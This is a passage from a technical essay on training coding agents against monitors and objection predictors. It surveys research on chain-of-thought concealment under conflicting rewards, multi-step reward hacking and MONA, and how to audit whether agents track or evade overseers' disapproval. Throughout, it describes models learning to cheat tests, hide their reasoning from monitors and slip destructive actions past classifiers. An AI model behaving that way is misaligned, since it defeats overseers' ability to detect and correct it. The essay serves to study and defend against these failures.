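An agent has less reason to evade a predictor if it can earn full marks honestly. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, turn this into a prediction that developers can make before training. They consider models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. One part of the reward depends on the reasoning and another on the answer, and the two parts can be related in three ways:

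- They are *in conflict* if reasoning that scores well can't describe the work needed for a high-scoring answer. This happens when a model earns points for cheating on tests and loses points for writing about cheating.
- They are *orthogonal* if the model can satisfy both and still describe its work accurately. For example, a rule that all reasoning must be in capital letters doesn't stop a model from writing down what it plans to do.
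- They are *aligned* if writing better reasoning also leads to better answers.

In experiments with two tasks, monitors could no longer follow the model's reasoning when the rewards conflicted, but still could when the rewards were orthogonal or aligned. Cundy and Gleave note that Baker and colleagues (2025) had already found that penalising a model's visible plans to cheat can change what it writes without ending the cheating. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier studies applied such pressure and found no concealment.

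The same test is useful for penalties on actions. In the branch clean-up, the grader gave 1 point for clearing every branch and 0.6 for clearing only the local ones, so the agent lost points by respecting the overseer's wishes. The mirror push scored 0.9 and the local clean-up 0.5. Giving the local clean-up the full point would raise its score to 0.9 as well, which would remove the incentive to evade without improving the predictor.

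*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) describes a case where training on probes went well. Some probes flag factual claims that the model has probably made up. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes score the result. The training may have worked partly because scoring well did not conflict with honesty, since the model could always earn a good score by withdrawing a false claim. With the probes running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to state falsehoods than the original. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the grader with web search that supplied their training labels.

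Most of that improvement came from corrections while the model was in use, and only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Prasad and colleagues also had the probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, so that the trained model couldn't lower its score by changing its own internal activity. This precaution isn't enough by itself. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and some of their models still learned to lie undetected.

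### Runs that differ only by chance

Training with the same predictor and settings can end in either tracking or evasion. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing one visible test. Hidden tests then showed whether the program solved the problem or only passed the visible test. They penalised the model with one of three monitors. One was a probe, and the other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because cheating answers tended to come early.

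All three monitors had passed the same check before training. They rated a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 73% to 78% of the time. The researchers then trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed:

| Monitor in the reward | Cheating answers after training | Typical monitor score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | |
| Probe | 95%, 96%, 97% | Almost zero |
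| Early commitment, five points in the reasoning | 16%, 88%, 94% | Zero |
| Early commitment, one point in the reasoning | 9%, 13%, 93% | Zero |

With either early-commitment monitor, a developer who looked only at the final scores couldn't have told the runs with little cheating from the runs with almost nothing but cheating. With the one-point monitor, the average score was lower in the run with the most cheating. Three runs per monitor are too few to say which monitor works better, and even the best runs contained some cheating.

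The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it at the end of the model's program, but during training the software read it after an extra exchange appended to the program. There it gave a score near zero from the first recorded step, so these runs amounted to training with no monitor. Predicted objections can therefore be low, without any tracking or evasion, because the predictor never worked where training used it.

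### Training a model to reveal more

A developer can also leave the monitor out of the reward and train the model to write more informative reasoning. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reported that this can repair a model that has learned to conceal what it is doing. For each prompt, their program samples several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

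log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability of that answer after all the sampled reasoning)

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other samples. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the logarithm would be zero, because the reasoning would give a reader no help in predicting the answer.

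The training focuses on the least informative reasoning. A separate constraint limits how much the model can change which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving words a private meaning. Because the reward doesn't depend on any monitor, the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses.

Anwar and colleagues began with a coding model that they had trained to cheat on tests and evade a monitor that reads its reasoning:

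| | Cheating answers | Correct answers | Cheating the monitor caught | Other answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating made up about 85% of all answers before this training and about 17% after training with the constraint. The version trained without the constraint left even less undetected cheating, but it solved fewer than half as many problems and produced many more false alarms.

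A second model had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers and to conceal its reasons. After the training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. The training also helped with models that nobody had taught to conceal anything, as monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether an answer would be unsafe on three safety benchmarks.

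The model isn't rewarded for behaving better, so the fall in cheating needs explaining. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model keeps its behaviour but exposes it, from *replacement*, in which different reasoning leads it to behave differently. Most of the gain in correct programs came from replacement. The model began to write the kind of reasoning that, even before training, it had tended to follow with correct code. The remaining misconduct was also easier to spot, which fits revelation.

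A developer could train an agent this way and then apply an objection predictor to its reasoning as a safeguard, without using the predictor's score as a penalty. But so far the method has undone concealment only in models researchers had deliberately trained to conceal things, and the coding monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training that again rewards evasion.

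### Evasion built up over several steps

An agent can also reach a bad result through steps that each look harmless, as when a coding agent schedules the midnight job from the earlier example and later deletes the local branches. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, where at least two steps are necessary and no single step is enough. A more accurate objection predictor may not help, because a careful overseer might see nothing wrong with any single step.

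Ordinary reinforcement learning discovers such sequences because it passes later rewards back to earlier actions. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that connection. The agent learns to maximise a different quantity at each step:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval

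The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it can't depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

Suppose the agent schedules the midnight job and earns 1 point 20 steps later, when the server is clear. With a discount factor of 0.99, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the scheduling with about 0.82 points. Under MONA, the scheduling earns only the overseer's rating of the job when the agent proposes it, which is zero if the overseer sees no need for the job.

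Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

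In another setting, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training and MONA both produced models that almost never triggered the monitor, so the two looked equally good when judged by predicted objections. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, which showed that it had learned evasion and was still using nationality. The MONA model's score didn't change, so its training had led to tracking.

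The third setting was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can collect the reward twice by interfering with the camera. In one version of the experiment, the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never did it and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures, which come from the original release.

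The source of the approval was critical. In a variation on the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The trained model's summaries again led to decisions that depended on nationality, even though no reward was passed back to earlier steps. The developer therefore has to base approval on whether a step seems sensible, not on the result of running the plan.

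### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't help when the harmful conduct fits into a single step. The mirror push is one command, so if the overseer or the predictor misunderstands it, MONA rewards it just as ordinary training would. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they expect single-step problems to be easier to detect. They also note that MONA only removes an incentive, so a model that acquired long-term aims in some other way could still pursue them.

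The agent also misses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have rated that move poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems available in January 2025. They saw it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

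Under MONA, late objections also lose their effect. An objection raised when the shared branches disappear can't discourage the agent from scheduling the job, so the overseer has to foresee the problem when the agent proposes the job.

Farquhar and colleagues connect their aim to *approval-directed agents*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Christiano's rating is close to the opposite of disapproval, since it comes from careful thought rather than a quick click. He expected mistakes in the set-up to do limited damage, because careless ratings would produce a careless agent, whereas a wrongly specified goal might produce one that works against its user. But an agent that searches for the highest rating can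 also find actions that the overseer rates highly by mistake, and Cundy and Gleave's on-policy models suggest how far such a search can go.

Nobody can consider every step of every training run at length, so a learned model would have to supply much of the approval. Heath tried this in the camera game, setting the approval to the predicted chance that the agent was behaving as intended minus the predicted chance that it was cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Like the simulated lander that avoids objections by never landing, it avoided cheating mostly by failing at the task. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiment lasted about a million. The short run also gave the agent little opportunity to discover errors in the learned approval, so the absence of cheating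 is weak evidence that a longer run would be safe.

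## Testing whether the prediction still matches disapproval

A developer can't tell from predicted objections alone whether they still match overseers' disapproval or the agent has learned to evade the predictor. For an independent check, careful reviewers who have the relevant facts can judge a sample of the agent's actions. The developer repeats this audit on each newly trained agent and compares the reviewers' verdicts with the predicted objections and the agent's success at its tasks.

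### Keeping some reviewers out of training

Training on the careful verdicts would spoil the test, even though they would make excellent training data. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which one training method in ten produces a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of badly behaved ones. Suppose a developer trains 100 models without using the test and then discards those that fail. Nine well-behaved models and nine badly behaved ones remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being well-behaved. If the developer instead trains each model to pass, and badly behaved models can easily learn to do so, the chance probably stays near 10%.

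The post presents the 10% as a likely outcome, but this may be too pessimistic, since Cundy and Gleave got mostly honest models by training against accurate detectors. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others are more useful when held back for testing. A developer can train on objections that are easy to collect in large numbers and hold back the careful verdicts for testing.

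Repeated testing also weakens the audit. If an evading agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who audits ten such agents has a 40% chance of passing at least one. Requiring each agent to pass a second audit with a fresh sample reduces this to about 2.5%.

Reviewers need to see what an action did, such as a list of the branches that a mirror push removed from the server. They shouldn't know whether the predictor blocked the action, and small mistakes can reveal this kind of information. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, had people check an automated overseer's verdicts and later found that the episode names in one check had contained the right answers. In another check, three mistyped verdicts out of 60 lowered the agreement score from 0.92 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

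Careful reviewers also make mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. A developer can measure these errors by including cases with known answers and then correct for them:

true rate = (share condemned − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

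If reviewers condemn 5% of the sample, catch 80% of the known bad actions and wrongly condemn 2% of the known good ones, the true rate of bad actions is about (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 3.8%.

### Sampling what the predictor allowed

Reviewing blocked actions reveals only false alarms, because the misses are among the actions that the predictor allowed. Most actions fall into that group, so the developer has to scale up the results. Here is an invented audit of 10,000 actions:

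| Predictor's decision | Actions | Reviewed | Reviewers disapprove of | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 98 |
| Blocked | 200 | 100 | 40 | 80 |

The predictor let through an estimated 98 of 178 objectionable actions, a false-negative rate of 55%. Simply adding up the reviewed cases would give 3 out of 43, or 7%.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. A classifier had sorted written instructions for coding agents into three groups, and two people independently labelled 60 from each group without knowing the classifier's answers. Each labelled instruction stood for about 63 others in the largest group but 2.4 in the smallest. The classifier's estimated recall was 67%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 87%. The interval is probably wide because each miss in the largest group had a large effect on the estimate.

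Some cases will have no clear answer. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of changes to security-detection rules, left out cases the rater couldn't decide and reported how often this happened. In an audit of disapproval, many undecided cases would suggest that the overseer's wishes are unclear, a problem that a better predictor can't fix.

The sample also has to include actions that never reached the predictor. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81% of the actions it should have stopped went ahead. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Agents often edited such a file when the usual command was unavailable. An audit of the classifier's decisions alone would have missed these edits. The 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's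 launch figure of 17%, because the requests were much harder than ordinary traffic.

A developer can also combine auditing with everyday review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person reviews every action for which the predictor's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random fraction γ of the rest. Each error found in a random check counts as 1/γ errors, or 50 if γ is 2%, because only a fraction γ of those actions are checked. When too many errors go uncaught, the method raises the threshold so that people review more actions.

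Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review stays within (1/η + 1/γ) / *n* of the developer's target, where *n* is the expected number of errors and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With γ at 2% and only 20 errors, the margin is at least 50/20, or 250 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share at all. For rare errors, they instead limit escaped errors as a share of all actions, with the number of actions in place of *n*. Both guarantees assume that the reviewer is always right. The reviewer's verdicts also adjust the threshold, so the developer still needs other reviewers for an independent audit.

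### Auditing the trained agent's own actions

The developer has to repeat the audit after training, because the agent may now do things the predictor has rarely encountered. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about models that judge writing. Their agreement with labels on a fixed set of stories doesn't establish that they can judge what a model writes later in training. A new version of the predictor also needs a new audit. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research says it expects to test such systems periodically, and whenever a new version ships or the agents become riskier.

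*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a good result. It trained a small language model on a judging model's scores and checked all 25,600 of the small model's answers in each run against an answer key the judge never received. The average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the small model was not raising its score by finding answers the judge overrated. Disapproval has no answer key, so a developer has to estimate the same gap from a sample.

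*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) explains that auditing only new actions can make a good predictor look bad. Suppose a predictor detects only destructive deletions. At first, most of the agent's bad actions are deletions, so the predictor usually rates a bad action as riskier than an acceptable one. Once the agent stops deleting things, its remaining bad actions might be emails to the wrong customers, which the predictor can't recognise.

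If the predictor detects deletions perfectly but no other bad actions, and those others make up a share *q* of all bad actions, the chance that it ranks a random bad action above a random acceptable one is 1 − *q*/2, counting ties as half. As *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.96, this chance falls from 0.90 to 0.52, even though the predictor still detects deletions perfectly. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a model learned to answer maths problems correctly and in a required format. A checker meant only for the format fell from 0.92 to 0.51 on this measure, but it still separated wrongly formatted answers from successful ones almost perfectly.

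If a developer responded to the lower score by retraining the predictor only on new actions, the predictor could stop recognising deletions. In another test, retraining on new outputs damaged the checker in every comparison, but keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage. A developer therefore needs new actions to find new kinds of evasion, and a fixed set of old failures to check that the predictor still recognises those.

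### Reading three rates together

The developer can now compare three rates before and after training, using the same tasks each time:

| Predicted objections | Audited disapproval | Task success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | Holds | All well: the agent is tracking |
| Fall | Does not fall | Often holds or rises | Evasion |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | Idleness or excess caution |

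An agent may improve while also doing more that the predictor misses, as when predicted objections fall from 10 to 1 per 100 tasks but audited disapproval falls only from 10 to 6. Predicted objections near zero from the first training step suggest that the predictor isn't working in the training software, as with Zhou and Tao's probe. Running known bad actions through that software would check this.

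The rates should be per task, because an agent can lower its rate per action by adding harmless actions. If it lists the branches 20 times before deleting them, the deletion becomes a smaller share of its actions but does the same damage. If a shield is running, reviewers should also judge the actions it blocked. Otherwise the shield could lower audited disapproval while the agent keeps proposing the same deletions.

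Task success also needs its own definition, because the invented grader from the branch example would give a lower score to an agent that learned to leave the remote branches alone. Reviewers can instead judge whether the agent did what the user wanted.

### How much a small audit can show

At launch, auto mode missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions, or 17%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

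(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. If a second version missed five of another 52 cases, its observed rate would be 9.6%, but the two intervals would overlap so much that the improvement could easily be due to chance.

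An audit can find no misses even when the true miss rate is above zero. If that rate is *r*, the chance of finding no misses in 300 independent cases is (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%. A clean audit of 300 dangerous actions is therefore still consistent with a miss rate of about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a clean audit of about 3,000 dangerous actions.

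A random sample of allowed actions is even less informative when objectionable actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is objectionable and the predictor lets everything through. Reviewers who check 300 allowed actions will find nothing wrong 74% of the time. The developer can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling a larger share of commands that delete, publish or send things, then weighting the results as before.

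Changes in disapproval are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disapproval from 8% of tasks to 4%, a developer needs to audit about 550 tasks before training and another 550 afterward. Auditing 550 actions from a few long sessions isn't enough, because one misunderstood request can cause many bad actions.

### Re-grading real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode shows why the choice of sample matters. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level tested.

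Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval. With 1,000 sessions in each group, the difference of 3.9 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 5.6 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

The rates also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 1,000 manual sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 72 of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. The real shares of flagged sessions could equally well make auto mode look better than the published figures do.

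Users also chose their mode. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves, and users who followed that advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval. This could produce part of the gap even if both modes were equally safe. Experience may matter too. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%.

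The comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevents. Later comparisons will have a different selection problem. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, so manual sessions now come mostly from people who chose that mode or kept an old setting. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by assigning the starting mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions.

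Apollo Research's attacks led Anthropic to strengthen auto mode. In a retest afterward, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7% across shared and held-out attacks together. On the held-out attacks alone, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

### Counting interventions

A simpler test is whether the overseer intervenes less afterwards. Zavattari and colleagues designed their October 2026 study around this question. They treat each intervention as an experimental result because it marks a moment when the model's computation went wrong, and researchers can examine the model's internals at that moment.

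The study examined small language models that ask needless questions. For example, when told to send the draft addressed to Sam, such a model might ask which draft, even though there is only one. Most of the models did this on 82–93% of clear requests, but one did it on only about 36%. The overseer was a program that knew the right answers.

In four of the five models, the internal activity indicated that the request was clear even when the model asked a question. In one of these models, changing the activity that led to the question whenever this happened reduced interventions from between 65 and 72 per 200 tasks to at most nine. Telling the same model not to ask unnecessary questions increased interventions.

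The study's main measure is the overseer's burden:

burden = (tasks watched + 2 × interventions) / all tasks

If the overseer watches 61 of 200 tasks and intervenes in 10, the burden is 81/200, or about 0.41. The overseer watches less as its trust grows. Trust rises after each watched task without a problem and drops to zero after an intervention. Unwatched failures add nothing to the burden.

This measure can't distinguish tracking from evasion. Suppose one coding agent deletes only local branches, while another uses a mirror push that the overseer mistakes for a routine update. The overseer doesn't intervene in either case, so it trusts both agents more over time and eventually watches only one task in 20. Both then have a burden of 0.05, even though the second agent keeps destroying shared work. The overseer program in the experiment recognised every failure in the tasks it watched, but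 a real overseer may not. Zavattari and colleagues also counted failures in the unwatched tasks, which a developer can estimate only with an audit.

Fewer interventions can also hide that a model has become too reluctant to ask questions. When the researchers retrained one model on the overseer's corrections, the burden on the overseer fell by 78% to 86%, but the model asked 11 to 14 fewer of the about 100 questions it should have asked.

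The number of interventions also depends on how people supervise. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, which is consistent with an improving agent. But experienced users of the product interrupt in about 9% of turns and newer users in 5%, probably because experienced users let the agent work and step in later. The rate can therefore change when the users change, even if the agent behaves the same.

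### What to do about each finding

If the auditors disagree with the recorded objections, the developer should relabel the log. The predictor may have learned its mistakes from tired reviewers' labels, and correcting the labels greatly reduced the agent's deaths in *Road Runner*. Reviewers other than the auditors should do the relabelling, so that the audit verdicts stay out of training. If an audited case enters the training data, the developer has to remove it from the audit set.

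If the labels are right but the predictor misses a new kind of action, the developer should retrain the predictor. If an audit uncovers mirror pushes, for example, the developer can collect new examples of them and have people outside the audit label them. The training data should also include old failures, such as explicit deletions. The developer should then test the retrained predictor on a fresh sample.

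If disapproval and task success have both fallen, retraining the predictor may not help. The developer should check whether the predictor blocks acceptable actions and, if it does, relabel those actions or adjust the threshold. If the predictor is accurate, the agent probably needs a better reward for completing the task, or a starting policy that already does useful work.

Some actions should go back to human review. Even if an audit of 300 dangerous actions finds no misses, the predictor could still have a miss rate of 1%, so an agent that attempts 1,000 irreversible deletions could carry out ten. Human review helps only if people miss fewer dangerous actions than the predictor does, and Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The developer should therefore send reviewers only a few actions, explain each one's effects, and include known bad cases to measure how many the reviewers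 catch.

If audited disapproval stays high after the developer has corrected the labels and retrained the predictor, they should stop using the predictor as a penalty. A better detector or less exploration might prevent evasion, but each further round of training can teach the agent to exploit errors that the audit hasn't found. Removing the penalty won't undo what the agent has learned, so the developer should return to a version of the agent saved before training with the penalty began. They can still use the predictor to block that version's actions or alert a person, because that version hasn't been trained to get past it.
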